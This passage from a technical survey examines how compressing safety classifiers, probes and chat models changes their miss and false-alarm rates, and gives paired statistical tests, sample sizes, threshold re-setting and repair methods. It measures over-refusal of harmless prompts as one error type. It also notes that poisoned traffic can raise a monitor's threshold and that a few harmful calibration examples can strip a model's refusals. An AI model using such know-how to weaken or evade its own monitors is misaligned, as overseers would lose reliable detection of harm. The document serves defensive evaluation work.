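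### Monitors that are themselves small

The other way to save money is to make the monitor smaller. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use* (2025), Cunningham, Peng and colleagues compared cheap monitors at Anthropic for detecting prompts that seek instructions for biological weapons. They trained separate classifiers of several sizes and monitors that reuse the main model's own computation. The costs of the monitors that reuse computation are illustrative, because Anthropic keeps the architecture confidential.

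| Monitor | Cost, relative to the main model | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Probe on the average activation | about 0.1% | worse than a separate model costing 0.6% |
| Probe with a moving average over tokens | about 0.1% | between separate models costing 2% and 9% |
| Main model with its last layer retrained | about 4% | similar to a separate model costing 25% |

The measure used in this table is better than AUROC for comparing original and compressed monitors. It is the area under a curve that shows the share of harm caught at each false-alarm rate, with false-alarm rates on a logarithmic scale from 0.1% to 10%. Rates between 0.1% and 1% therefore get half of the weight, compared with less than 1% in ordinary AUROC.

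The study compares monitors of different sizes, but none of the small models was a compressed copy of a larger one, so it doesn't show how compression changes a given monitor. Many of its harmless test prompts look harmful, so Cunningham and colleagues expect much lower false-alarm rates on ordinary traffic.

They also tested two-stage systems, with a low-compute monitor first and a classifier as large as the main model second. The best first stages cut compute more than tenfold without a significant loss in performance. *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights of January 2026* describes a later two-stage system from Anthropic, with probes that read every layer of Claude Sonnet 4.

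A shift in the first stage affects such a system in two different ways. The cost per harmless prompt is

$$\text{cost} = c_1 + f\,c_2$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two stages and $f$ is the first stage's false-alarm rate. Suppose the probe costs 0.1% as much as the main model and the second stage costs 100%. If the probe's false-alarm rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%, as in Shire and Kim's worst case, monitoring would go from 1.1% of the main model's cost to 15.2%. The bill would make that obvious, and the second stage would clear most of the false alarms before users noticed. A drop in detection is harder to see. If the probe caught 36.5% of harm where it had caught 73.8%, and the second stage recognised 90% of what it received, the whole system would go from catching 66% of harm to 33%. The second stage would look as accurate as ever, because the missed prompts never reach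 it.

The evidence is thinnest for small or distilled monitors that read a model's reasoning or an agent's actions. Some studies measure such monitors at fixed thresholds. Shire and Kim report that in 2025 Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a probe for deceptive answers. It had an AUROC above 0.998, but with the threshold set for 1% false alarms, it still missed 4% of deceptive answers on one dataset. In October 2026, Gao measured the detection and false-alarm rates of probes on AI agents, with thresholds fixed in advance. Both studies kept the watched model the same, so neither shows the effect of compression.

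The findings on distilled guards probably apply to distilled text monitors, since both are language models that give a verdict. But two features of monitoring could magnify a small drift.

A monitor that checks each of an agent's actions separately has many chances to raise a false alarm in one run. If its false-alarm rate is 1% per action and its errors are independent, a harmless run of 50 actions has a 39% chance of at least one false alarm. At a 2% rate, the chance is 64%. The real figures would be lower because errors within a run tend to have the same cause. Even so, a deployer who stops a run at the first alarm should measure false alarms per run as well as per action.

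The length of a text can also affect a monitor's errors. The moving-average probe in Anthropic's study averages its scores over neighbouring tokens and uses the highest average, so a longer text has more chances to cross the threshold. If compression makes a model reason at greater length, this kind of monitor could raise more false alarms even if no token's score changed. Duan's results also hint that monitors of a model's output are more fragile than monitors of its input. In a check of 12 results, AUROC fell by 0.082 for probes that read responses and by 0.030 for probes that read prompts.

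How a team can test a monitor after compression depends on which model the team compressed. If it compressed only the monitor, it can run the old and new monitors on the same recorded transcripts. If it compressed the watched model, the old transcripts no longer represent the monitor's inputs, so the team has to record and label new runs.

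## Deciding whether a change is small enough

Suppose a team runs an original guard and its compressed version on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless items. The two give the same verdict on most items, and the table counts the rest (the numbers are invented).

| | Harmful items | Harmless items | All items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the original was right | 38 | 6 | 44 |
| Only the compressed model was right | 14 | 30 | 44 |
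| Change in error rate (points) | +2.4 | −2.4 | 0 |
| 90% interval for the change | +1.2 to +3.6 | −3.4 to −1.4 | −0.8 to +0.8 |

The compressed guard misses 24 more harmful items and raises 24 fewer false alarms, so its accuracy is the same as the original's. A significance test on all 2,000 items gives a p-value of 1, which is no evidence of a change. But the results on the harmful items alone show that the miss rate almost certainly rose.

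### Testing each error separately

The usual test for paired results like these is McNemar's, which dates from 1947. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, adapted it at Amazon to check whether an optimized language model has got worse. The test ignores every item that both models get right or both get wrong. Suppose $b$ items went from right to wrong and $c$ from wrong to right. If compression did no net harm, each of these flips was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The p-value is the chance that $b + c$ fair tosses would produce at least $b$ changes for the worse:

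$$p = \sum_{k=b}^{b+c} \binom{b+c}{k} \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{b+c}$$

For the harmful items, the chance of at least 38 heads in 52 tosses of a fair coin is about 0.0006. For the harmless items, the chance of at least 6 heads in 36 tosses is nearly 1, so there is no sign of extra false alarms. The test is one-sided because it checks only for deterioration. It is exact because it uses the coin-toss probabilities directly, whereas McNemar's original version approximated them.

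Pairing the items makes the test much more sensitive. If the original guard missed 100 of the 1,000 harmful items, the compressed one missed 124. With only those two totals, we would have to treat them as separate samples, and the one-sided p-value would be about 0.04 instead of 0.0006.

Kübler and colleagues ran versions of Llama 3.1 8B on 25,282 benchmark questions:

| Version | Answers that flipped | Change in accuracy (points) | One-sided p |
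|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, run again | 1.3% | +0.02 | 0.63 |
| 8-bit floating point | 8.7% | +0.04 | 0.60 |
| 8-bit cache and attention | 9.0% | −0.79 | 0.00002 |
| 4-bit weights | 12.6% | −1.73 | below 0.00001 |

The two 8-bit versions flipped almost the same share of answers, but only one got worse. Counting flips without recording their direction therefore can't show harm.

The test also can't identify the cause of a change. A 70-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights fell from 57% accuracy to 18%, and Kübler and colleagues suspect a bug in the serving software, because the same model file did much better on other software. A deployer using the suspected software would still get the low accuracy.

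### No significant difference is not the same as no difference

Suppose a smaller test, with 100 harmful items, finds 4 new misses and 1 miss repaired. The p-value is 0.19, and the team might report that compression had no significant effect. But the miss rate in the sample rose by 3 points, and the 90% interval runs from roughly −0.6 to +6.6 points, so the test was too small to tell whether compression raised the miss rate. With 1,000 items and the same proportions, the p-value would be about 0.00001.

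This mistake is common in other fields too. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) cites a survey of one psychology journal in which about 38% of the articles with non-significant results treated them as evidence of no effect.

Under the rule "release unless we find harm", a harmful change is more likely to be approved if the test is small. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) gives an example in which a model's true score has fallen by 0.20, four times the tolerance of 0.05, and the measurement has a standard error of 0.10. A rule that blocks the model only when the drop is demonstrably larger than the tolerance would release it 56% of the time, while a rule that requires evidence that the drop is smaller than the tolerance would release it 0.08% of the time.

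### A tolerance for each error

The second rule is a non-inferiority test. Before testing, the team declares a tolerance $m$ for each error rate. It then calculates the change $D$ and its standard error from the flips among the $n$ items of that class:

$$D = \frac{b-c}{n}, \qquad SE = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

The compressed model passes if $D + 1.645 \times SE$, the upper end of the 90% interval, is below $m$. If the true change were as large as $m$, the model would pass only about 5% of the time.

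In the example, the standard error for misses is 0.72 points, so the upper end is 3.6 points. The compressed guard fails with a tolerance of 2 points. It would pass with a tolerance of 4, even though misses have almost certainly risen, because the rise is smaller than the team had said it would accept. False alarms pass at any tolerance.

The same test on overall accuracy would give the wrong answer, because changes in the two errors cancel out. The interval for all 2,000 items runs from −0.8 to +0.8 points, so accuracy would pass even with a tolerance of 1 point.

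Medical researchers already test the two errors separately. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* describes a study that set tolerances in advance of 5 points each for sensitivity (the share of cancers caught) and specificity (the share of healthy cases cleared).

The model has to pass both tests, each at the full 5% level. *Efficient Noninferiority Testing Procedures for Simultaneously Assessing Sensitivity and Specificity* (Shan, Amei and Young, 2015) uses a looser rule, under which the two levels only have to multiply to 5%, or about 22% each if they are equal. A guard with no extra false alarms could then pass about 22% of the time even if it were right at the limit for misses.

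The interval above relies on a normal approximation, which can be unreliable for small samples. In their calculations, a test of this kind with 20 items per class and tolerances of 5 points wrongly passed 12.9% of the time instead of the intended 5%. With 50 items per class, it wrongly passed 8.2% of the time. When there are only a few flips, the team should use an exact method, which statistical software can compute.

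### How many items the test needs

If compression hasn't changed an error rate, the standard error of the measured change is $\sqrt{d/n}$, where $d$ is the share of items in that class that flip in either direction. To have an 80% chance of passing, the tolerance must be at least 1.645 + 0.842 standard errors. (The first number sets the 5% risk of a wrong approval and the second the 80% chance of a right one.) Solving for $n$ gives

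$$n = \left(\frac{(1.645 + 0.842)\sqrt{d}}{m}\right)^2$$

If 5% of harmful items flip and the tolerance for misses is 2 percentage points, the team needs about 773 harmful items. If 0.5% of harmless items flip and the tolerance for false alarms is 0.25 points, it needs about 4,950 harmless ones. Halving a tolerance quadruples the number of items needed.

These figures are optimistic in two ways. First, they assume that compression does no harm. If it adds 1 point of misses, only 1 point of the 2-point tolerance is left, and the test needs about 3,100 harmful items instead of 773. Second, they give each test an 80% chance of passing, but both tests have to pass. *Blinded sample size re-estimation in a comparative diagnostic accuracy study* points out that the overall chance of passing is the product of the two separate chances, which here is 64%. Raising it to 80% takes about 1,050 harmful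 items and 6,700 harmless ones.

The team can estimate $d$ from a pilot run of a few hundred items. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) makes the general case for doing this arithmetic, so that a laboratory knows what conclusions a result could support before it pays for the evaluation.

A team can save work in two ways. Only flips affect the measured change, so a team that uses ordinary traffic for its harmless items can run both models on all of it and have people label only the disagreements. With a 0.5% flip rate, that is about 25 labels for the 4,950 items. The team can also leave out items that are unlikely to flip. Kübler and colleagues ran an original model ten times with some randomness and dropped the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed almost half of a 12,032-question benchmark but kept 86% of the flips caused by 4-bit weights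 and 89% of those caused by an 8-bit cache. A guard's decision margins would serve the same purpose. The omitted items must still count in $n$ as items that didn't flip, and a random sample of them is worth running because compression occasionally reverses confident decisions.

Some teams run an equivalence test, which checks whether an error rate has changed by less than the tolerance in either direction. When the true change is zero, the sample-size calculation for this test uses 1.282 in place of 0.842, following Lakens's formula. The first example would then need about 1,070 harmful items instead of 773. The one-sided test is usually enough for approval, because deployers seldom object to fewer misses.

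### What published comparisons show, and what they omit

Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, examined how well the usual evidence supports claims that a compressed model is as good as its original. Singh collected public item-by-item results for 1,707 comparisons, each of one compressed model with its original on one task, covering models with 1.3 to 405 billion parameters. At the median, 12.0% of items flipped between right and wrong while accuracy changed by 2.2 points, so about five times as many items flipped as the net change would suggest.

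Better compression reduced both numbers, but their ratio stayed about the same. The medians were 13.7% and 2.6 points in the 1,398 comparisons that mostly involved hobbyists' versions of 2023 models, and 4.8% and 0.9 points in 309 comparisons of Red Hat's later versions of Llama 3.1.

In 145 of the 1,707 comparisons, the compressed model had exactly the same accuracy as the original, but in 128 of those the two models got different items right. The most extreme case was a geography test of 198 questions, where 34 answers went from right to wrong and 34 from wrong to right. With a tolerance of 2 points, about 70% of the older comparisons and 78% of the newer ones showed neither equivalence nor a significant difference.

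Singh then compared two 4-bit methods, GPTQ and AWQ, on four models and two benchmarks. Singh repeated each comparison with five random draws of the sample text that guides the rounding, giving both methods the same draw each time. In 5 of the 8 combinations of model and benchmark, which method scored higher depended on the draw. Three of these reversals were on a maths benchmark with only 1,000 questions, where sampling noise could account for much of the difference. The two on the larger benchmark, with 14,042 questions, are stronger evidence. These experiments did not involve safety classifiers, but they suggest that approval should apply to one specific compressed file. Running the same method again with new sample text produces a different model, which needs its own test.

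In the last part of the study, Singh audited published claims that a compressed model matches its original. Singh collected 17 from research papers, model cards and software vendors' documents, and excluded one because the recorded quotation didn't appear in its source. None of the remaining 16 sources stated a numerical tolerance in advance. None released item-level results for the tasks behind its claim, though three did so for other tasks. Ten made the claim only in words such as "negligible", and the other six gave a measured result.

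Five claims could not be checked numerically, in four cases because the source left out essential information, such as the number of items or the original model's score. Ten of the other eleven used enough items for a 2-point tolerance on accuracy, which is fairly loose. The exception, the original GPTQ paper, used 1,838 items but needed an estimated 2,010. Readers had no declared standard for judging these evaluations and no data to check.

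Singh's required sample sizes need a correction, however. They are for a two-sided equivalence test but use 0.842 where it should be 1.282. At those sizes, the chance of passing when nothing has changed is about 60%, not the stated 80%. The corrected figures are about 39% higher:

| Benchmark | Median flip rate | Items needed for a 2-point tolerance, Singh | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 4.8% | 749 | about 1,040 |
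| GSM8K | 7.7% | 1,184 | about 1,640 |
| MMLU | 14.0% | 2,164 | about 3,000 |
| All comparisons | 12.0% | 1,855 | about 2,570 |

The uncorrected figures are right for a one-sided non-inferiority test. The correction barely affects the audit. The ten adequate evaluations remain adequate. Singh treats the GPTQ paper as borderline, depending on the assumed flip rate, but after the correction it falls short at every flip rate Singh considers typical.

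Singh proposes a five-line reporting standard in which evaluators declare a tolerance, run the paired test at that tolerance, report flips beside the net change, compare the number of items with the number required, and release the item-level results. For a safety system, evaluators have to complete every line twice, once for misses and once for false alarms, because a report on overall accuracy alone could meet all five requirements and still hide the damage in the opening example.

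### Rare errors and small categories

A test that finds no errors only puts an upper limit on the error rate. For $n$ independent items, that limit is $1 - 0.05^{1/n}$ with 95% confidence. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) reports zero events in 20, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%. If a compressed guard shows no new misses on 100 chemical weapons prompts, the team can rule out a rate of new misses above about 3%, but not a lower one.

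The same arithmetic limits how strict a threshold a team can set. Suppose the team sets the threshold at the highest score among $n$ harmless items and flags only what scores above it. The chance that more than 5% of future harmless items will score higher is at most $0.95^n$, which first falls below 5% at $n = 59$. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives this minimum of 59 for a 5% false-alarm rate, and 29 for a 10% rate. For a 1% rate, the minimum is 299. These are the fewest harmless items that can support any threshold at these rates, and a threshold based on so few may be too high to catch much harm.

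The items also have to be independent and resemble future traffic. In analyzing AI agents, Gao counts ten attempts at one task as one unit, and by the same reasoning a team shouldn't count ten rewordings of one prompt as ten items. In one test, 100 harmless cases were enough to set thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 10%, but the rate on new tasks was 18.7% to 20.0%. Chance alone would rarely produce such a gap, so the new tasks probably differed from the old ones. In another test, only 23 harmless cases were available and the monitor set no threshold.

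Requiring every category or language to pass at the 5% level keeps the chance of approving a model that exceeds the tolerance in any of them at or below 5%, without further correction, but a harmless compression will often fail. With 14 categories and an 80% chance of passing each, a model whose miss rates had not changed would pass all of them only 4% of the time if the results were independent. For an 80% chance of passing all 14 at a 5% flip rate, each category needs about 1,800 harmful items with a 2-point tolerance, or about 290 with a 5-point tolerance. A reasonable compromise is a strict tolerance for the overall miss rate and a wider one for each category, with extra items for the most dangerous kinds of harm.

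McNemar's test is still useful for finding which category got worse. Kübler and colleagues combine benchmarks in three ways: pooling all the flips, taking the single most significant drop, and combining the p-values. For Llama 3.1 8B with 8-bit weights, the pooled test found no significant change (p = 0.21), while the other two gave p-values of about 0.013, which suggests that the damage was concentrated in some of the benchmarks. Teams that search many categories this way usually require stronger evidence in each to avoid false discoveries. This is sensible when looking for damage, but it makes a "release unless we find harm" rule even easier to pass, as *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* points out.

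### Choosing the tolerance

*How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) advises tying a tolerance to something concrete, such as a service agreement or a budget, instead of picking a round number. For a safety system, the obvious starting point is the number of extra errors the deployer would see. If a service handles $N$ prompts a day and a share $\pi$ of them is harmful, then

$$\text{extra misses} = N\pi\,m_{\text{miss}}, \qquad \text{extra false alarms} = N(1-\pi)\,m_{\text{alarm}}$$

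If a system receives a million prompts a day and one in a thousand is harmful, a 2-point rise in the miss rate means 20 more misses a day. A 0.25-point rise in the false-alarm rate means about 2,500 more false alarms a day, so the tolerated rise in the false-alarm rate usually has to be much smaller.

The next step is to put a cost on each type of error. Suppose the deployer will accept $5,000 a day in extra losses from compression, split equally between false alarms and misses. If a false alarm costs $1 in review time and lost goodwill, the deployer can accept 2,500 more a day, or 0.25 points. If a miss costs $500 on average, the deployer can accept 5 more, or 0.5 points. The worst harms need their own, stricter tolerances, because an average cost makes little sense when one successful request for help with a biological weapon could outweigh every other miss.

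A tolerance derived from costs may be hard to test. At a 5% flip rate, testing a tolerance of 0.5 points takes about 12,400 harmful items. A team without that many can write or collect more, choose a milder compression method that flips fewer decisions, or keep the original model. It should not loosen the tolerance to suit the test set. Lakens suggests something similar for psychologists who have no theoretical or practical basis for a limit, which is to use the smallest effect that the study has enough data to detect. For a guard, this would let a team accept more new misses because it had tested less.

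The original error rate also matters. A 2-point rise is modest for a guard that already misses 35% of harmful items, but it doubles the misses of one that misses 2%. Teams should always compare the new version with the original model. If a team compresses or updates a guard five times, and each time accepts 2 more points of misses than the previous version had, the guard could end up 10 points worse without ever failing a test.

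All of this has to happen before anyone sees the results. In *Choosing Quantized Code LLMs by File Size and Energy per Solved Task*, Patodiya (2026) compared 24 versions of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder, 21 of them compressed, on 542 tasks. Patodiya reports choosing the 3-point tolerance after seeing the data. The main verdicts stay the same for any tolerance between 2.6 and 3.1 points, but readers can't rely on them if they would have accepted only 2 points or if they wonder whether a different result would have led to a different tolerance.

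## Correcting the shift

When a compressed model fails one of its tolerance tests, the cause may be only a misplaced threshold. Moving the threshold is the remedy to try first because it doesn't change the weights and requires only harmless text. The other remedies are more demanding: recalibrating the scores, changing the compression, retraining a distilled model, and keeping the original model for doubtful cases.

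### Re-setting the threshold

Suppose the deployer wants a 1% false-alarm rate.

1. Collect harmless items from recent traffic, keep them apart from the compression data and the final test set, and have people confirm that they are harmless.
2. Freeze the compressed model, its prompt template and its serving software, and score every item.
3. Sort the scores from highest to lowest. With $n$ items and a target rate $\alpha$, calculate $k = \alpha(n+1)$, rounded down, and flag only what scores above the $k$-th highest.
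4. Repeat the before-and-after test at the new threshold, on harmful as well as harmless items.

With 1,000 items, $k$ is 10, so the ten highest scores determine the threshold, and the exact values of the other 990 don't matter as long as they are lower. With fewer than 99 items, $k$ is zero and the rule gives no threshold.

The rule comes from conformal prediction, a branch of statistics that derives guarantees from ranks. *ConformalGuard* (Bista, Jadhav and colleagues, 2026) applies it to language models that screen email. If future harmless items resemble the stored ones, the false-alarm rate is at most 1% on average over many repetitions of the procedure, but it can be higher in a single repetition. With 1,000 items, the true rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of repetitions, and with 10,000 items, between 0.8% and 1.2%. To be 95% sure of staying under 1% with only 1,000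 items, a deployer needs to use the fifth-highest score instead of the tenth, which will let more harmful items through.

The stored items also have to match real traffic, because thresholds set on one collection of ordinary chatbot conversations can perform differently on another. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts from one public collection, WildChat, flagged 2.0% to 3.6% of those from another, LMSYS-Chat-1M. Setting the thresholds on LMSYS instead made the monitors miss more harmful requests. Of 344 harmful requests that a chat model refused when worded bluntly but answered when worded more softly, Qwen3Guard missed 245 at the WildChat threshold and 330 at the LMSYS threshold.

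A subtler mismatch arises when the team collects only prompts that the old guard passed, which are the easiest to find. This set omits the harmless prompts that the old guard flagged, which have the highest scores. The new threshold is then too low, and false alarms exceed the target.

Because so few scores determine the threshold, a few wrong labels can ruin it, as Shire and Kim's worst-case test showed for probes. An attacker who knows that a service re-sets its threshold on live traffic could push the threshold up by sending harmful prompts that look like ordinary use. Reading the fifty highest-scoring items by hand takes little time and covers every item that could move the threshold. The team should also limit how many items come from any one account, and store the approved set where any change would be noticed.

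Some guards give a separate score for each kind of harm. With 14 categories, each at a 1% false-alarm rate, the overall false-alarm rate could reach 14%. Holding the overall rate to 1% means allowing each category about 0.07%. At that level, the rule needs at least 1,399 harmless items to set any threshold.

### Damage that no threshold repairs

The earlier worked example had harmless scores centred on 0, harmful scores centred on 3 and a threshold of 2.326. The table compares a fall of 0.3 in every score with a fall of 0.3 in harmful scores only. Each cell gives the false-alarm rate and the share of harm caught.

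| | Every score 0.3 lower | Only harmful scores 0.3 lower |
|---|---|---|
| Old threshold, 2.326 | 0.43%, 64.6% | 1.0%, 64.6% |
| Threshold re-set on harmless items | 1.0%, 75.0% (at 2.026) | 1.0%, 64.6% (still 2.326) |
| Threshold lowered until 75% is caught | 1.0%, 75.0% (at 2.026) | 2.1%, 75.0% (at 2.026) |
| AUROC (98.3% before compression) | 98.3% | 97.2% |

In the first case, moving the threshold fully corrects the shift. In the second, the scores for harmless prompts haven't changed, so the procedure leaves the threshold where it was. The false-alarm rate stays the same, but the guard catches ten fewer of every hundred harmful prompts. Moving the threshold to catch them again would double the false alarms. AUROC falls by about one point, which many teams would ignore.

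The last step of the procedure includes harmful test items because the team can't distinguish the two cases without them. If the catch rate is still too low after the team moves the threshold, the classes have become harder to separate and a different remedy is needed.

A chat model's refusals have no threshold to adjust. The nearest substitute is the system prompt, which reduced misses and slightly increased over-refusals in Anthropic's figures for Claude Fable 5.1. It affects harmful and harmless requests at once, so it can undo a general change in caution but can't restore a lost ability to tell the two apart.

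### Recalibrating the scores

Temperature scaling divides each score's log-odds by a positive constant $T$, chosen to make the scores fit the labels of a test set. A $T$ above 1 makes an overconfident model's scores less extreme. Scaling can't change the order of any two items. It also can't change any verdict at a threshold of 0.5, because the log-odds keep their sign, so it doesn't correct a uniform shift. Adding a constant to the log-odds as well would correct the shift, but so would moving the threshold.

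Isotonic regression is more flexible. It fits a step function that never decreases, so a higher raw score never gets a lower probability. Each flat step maps several raw scores to the same probability, which can leave fewer distinct thresholds to choose from. Both methods need labelled harmful and harmless items, and neither guarantees an error rate.

Bista and colleagues compared these methods with the conformal count on public collections of legitimate email, phishing and spam, aiming for a 1% false-alarm rate.

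| Classifier | Method | False alarms | Unwanted email caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, fine-tuned | Ordinary threshold or temperature scaling | 0.8% | 99.6% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Isotonic regression | 1.3% | 99.7% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | Conformal count | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Ordinary threshold, temperature or isotonic | 4.0% | 93.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Conformal count | 0.8% | 87.5% |
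| GPT-4o | Ordinary threshold, temperature or isotonic | 1.5% | 88.7% |
| GPT-4o | Conformal count | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The two chat models stated their scores as numbers, but Claude used only 11 different values and GPT-4o only 10. With so few values, temperature scaling and isotonic regression made exactly the same decisions as an ordinary threshold. Claude's overshoot from 1% to 4% is too large to be chance, since the team tuned those thresholds on 1,705 harmless emails. Ties may explain part of it, because software that flags emails scoring exactly at the threshold flags every harmless email with that score. Flagging only emails that score strictly above the threshold, as the conformal rule does, avoids this.

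The conformal count guarantees a limit on false alarms but not on misses. In GPT-4o's last row, it met that limit by missing almost half of the unwanted email. Averaging GPT-4o's scores over three runs with some randomness gave 105 distinct values and raised the catch rate to 73.2%, with 0.5% false alarms, but it required three times as many model runs. Breaking ties at random raised the catch rate to 80.0%, but 17.2% of decisions then depended on the random draw, which would be hard to explain to a user whose message a guard had blocked.

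The same counting method also works on harmful prompts, where it limits misses. Setting the threshold near the hundredth-lowest of 1,000 harmful scores keeps the average miss rate to about 10%. This guarantee is more fragile because it requires future harmful prompts to resemble the stored ones, and people trying to get past a guard reword their prompts until they differ from those.

For most deployers, temperature scaling and isotonic regression are worth the effort only if someone reads the score as a probability or other software combines it with a second score. Even then, the recalibrated score is accurate only if harm is as common in real traffic as in the test set.

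### Compressing less, or less evenly

If the classes have become harder to separate, the simplest repair is to use more bits. Abbas and colleagues tested eight small chat models and found no statistically significant change in refusals of harmless prompts at 8 bits. The largest change was 3.6 points, compared with 22.4 points at 4 bits. Individual 8-bit answers still depended on the batch, so 8-bit models need the full test too.

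The cache of intermediate results has its own bit width. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* measured both errors on XSTest. The table gives the share of harmless prompts that each model refused and, among the unsafe prompts it originally refused, the share it complied with after quantization.

| Model | Harmless refused: 16-bit | 4-bit | 3-bit | Refusals lost: 4-bit | 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
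| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.6% | 7.2% | 30.4% | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| DeepSeek-7B | 17.2% | 16.8% | 58.0% | 5.9% | 30.6% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 7.2% | 9.2% | 52.4% | 12.0% | 45.7% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4.8% | 97.2% | 92.8% | 60.4% | 59.9% |

At 3 bits, the first three models refuse more harmless prompts and answer more unsafe ones, so a system prompt can't be expected to fix both problems. At 4 bits, refusals of harmless prompts fall close to their original level, and most of the lost refusals of unsafe prompts return. Qwen-2.5-7B is the exception, because 4 bits damages it as badly as 3.

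Using more bits everywhere gives up some of the saving, so mixed precision keeps only the most sensitive layers or weights at a higher bit width. A team can find the sensitive layers by quantizing one layer at a time, counting the flips among harmful and harmless items separately, and ranking the layers by the damage. The saving may still be smaller than the lower bit widths suggest. *Activation Outliers in Transformer Quantization* (2026) found that mixed precision restored accuracy but didn't make the model faster.

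Chen and colleagues tested a version of this on Llama-2-7B. They scored each weight by multiplying it by its gradient, which estimates how much the model's answers depend on it. They then kept the highest-scoring weights at 16 bits and rounded the rest to 4. At a high sampling temperature, attacks succeeded 29.8% of the time on the original model, 37.1% with plain AWQ and 30.6% with the protected weights. The improvement held at the other five sampling settings. But by default they treated 60% of the weights as critical. If they used that default here, the weights averaged 11.2 bits each, which loses most of the saving from rounding them all to 4 bits.

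There is little evidence for using a layer's role in refusal to choose its precision. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) describes a plan that keeps the three layers most involved in refusal at 8 bits and rounds the six least involved to 2 bits. On a multilingual knowledge test, the plan did worse than two of three random plans with the same number of layers at each precision, and the paper claims no safety benefit for it. A team that tries mixed precision should compare its plan with random ones, because protecting any few layers may help. *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026) evaluates a method that protects selected weights, but its four safety benchmarks don't measure refusals of harmless requests.

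### Making safety part of the compression

Ordinary quantization methods are designed to keep the model's outputs or activations close to the original's on general text. This objective doesn't specifically protect refusals, so several teams have changed it.

Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, start from a common trick. Before rounding, the software multiplies the weights by a matrix and the activations by its inverse. The two cancel out, so the unrounded model is unchanged, but a well-chosen matrix makes the numbers easier to round. They choose it by minimising

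$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{chat}} \,\|\, q) - 0.75\,\text{KL}(p_{\text{base}} \,\|\, q)$$

where $q$ is the compressed model's output, $p_{\text{chat}}$ the original chat model's and $p_{\text{base}}$ that of the base model before chat training. The first term pulls the compressed model towards the chat model. The second pushes it away from the base model, over the 500 tokens on which the two differ most. The method needs no safety data, but it does need the base model, which a deployer may not have. It took 26 minutes for a 7-billion-parameter model, compared with 22 for the method it builds on.

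With weights and activations at 4 bits, Llama-3.1-8B scored 60.1 on SafetyBench with the correction, compared with 57.5 with the best standard method and 62.6 uncompressed. The gain over the best standard method was only 0.8 points on Llama-2-7B and 0.3 on Qwen2-7B. SafetyBench is a multiple-choice test of whether a model recognises the safe answer, and a model that passes it may still comply with a harmful request. The Llama-3.1 result may also overstate the method's benefit. When the team varied the strength of the correction, the score ranged from 58.1 to 60.1 without a clear trend, and they reported the best setting on the same benchmark.

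Another approach is to include harmful prompts in the calibration data and treat them differently from harmless ones. *Q-realign* (Tan, Song and colleagues, 2026) first trains a linear probe at each layer of a well-behaved model to separate harmful from harmless prompts. It then quantizes to 8 bits, aiming to reproduce the unrounded activations for harmless prompts and to push the activations for harmful prompts further onto the harmful side of the probe's boundary. The paper uses this method to repair models whose refusals had weakened in fine-tuning. On a version of Llama-2-7B fine-tuned on data that was 10% harmful, the harmful score on AdvBench fell from 44.2% to 8.7%, while accuracy on a general exam went from 48.3% to 47.8%. The repair took about 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. Because the method deliberately moves activations, a deployer who also runs a probe on the repaired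 model will need to reset that probe's threshold.

The examples used during compression have to show the right behaviour. Chen and colleagues compressed Llama-2-7B with AQLM, a 4-bit method that fine-tunes as it compresses, using first ten harmless examples and then ten harmful requests with harmful answers. Attacks succeeded 18.5% of the time with the harmless examples and 77.4% with the harmful ones. Anyone who can add a few harmful examples to the compression data can therefore remove most of the model's refusals.

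Quantization-aware training on ordinary text is not a repair by itself. In the same study, attacks on the 4-bit model succeeded 16.9% of the time with such training and 17.4% with plain AWQ. What helped was training on the original's own answers, which is the idea behind Q-resafe, the repair that Chen and colleagues propose. For each prompt $x$, they collect the original model's answer $y_o$ and the compressed model's answer $y_c$, then train the compressed model to prefer the first:

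$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y_o \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_o \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_c \mid x)}{\pi_0(y_c \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the compressed model before the repair, $\pi$ is the model after it, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls when the repaired model becomes more likely to give the original model's answer and less likely to give the compressed model's answer. The repair changes only the weights that matter most for safety.

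Updating 60% of the weights cut the attack success rate on a 4-bit Llama-2-7B from 42.2% to 1.8% in 1.2 GPU-hours. Updating 20% left it at 13.9%. Ordinary preference training of all the weights did about as well but took three times as long, so the preference data probably accounts for most of the improvement, and choosing which weights to update mainly saves time. The repaired model also scored 7.1 on a test of chat quality, compared with 6.65 for the original, so the training evidently did more than undo the rounding.

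None of these three papers reports refusals of harmless requests in its main results:

| Method | Harmful side | Harmless side |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive quantization (Wee), Llama-3.1-8B | SafetyBench 57.5 → 60.1 | General accuracy only |
| Q-realign (Tan), Llama-2-7B | Harmful score 44.2% → 8.7% | General accuracy only |
| Q-resafe (Chen), Llama-2-7B | Attack success 42.2% → 1.8% | Chat quality only |

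All three methods could make a model refuse too much. Pushing a model away from its base version strengthens whatever chat training taught it, including excess caution, and a probe may misclassify a harmless prompt that sounds harmful. A deployer who uses one of these methods has to measure over-refusal before and after, because the change can't be predicted from the published results.

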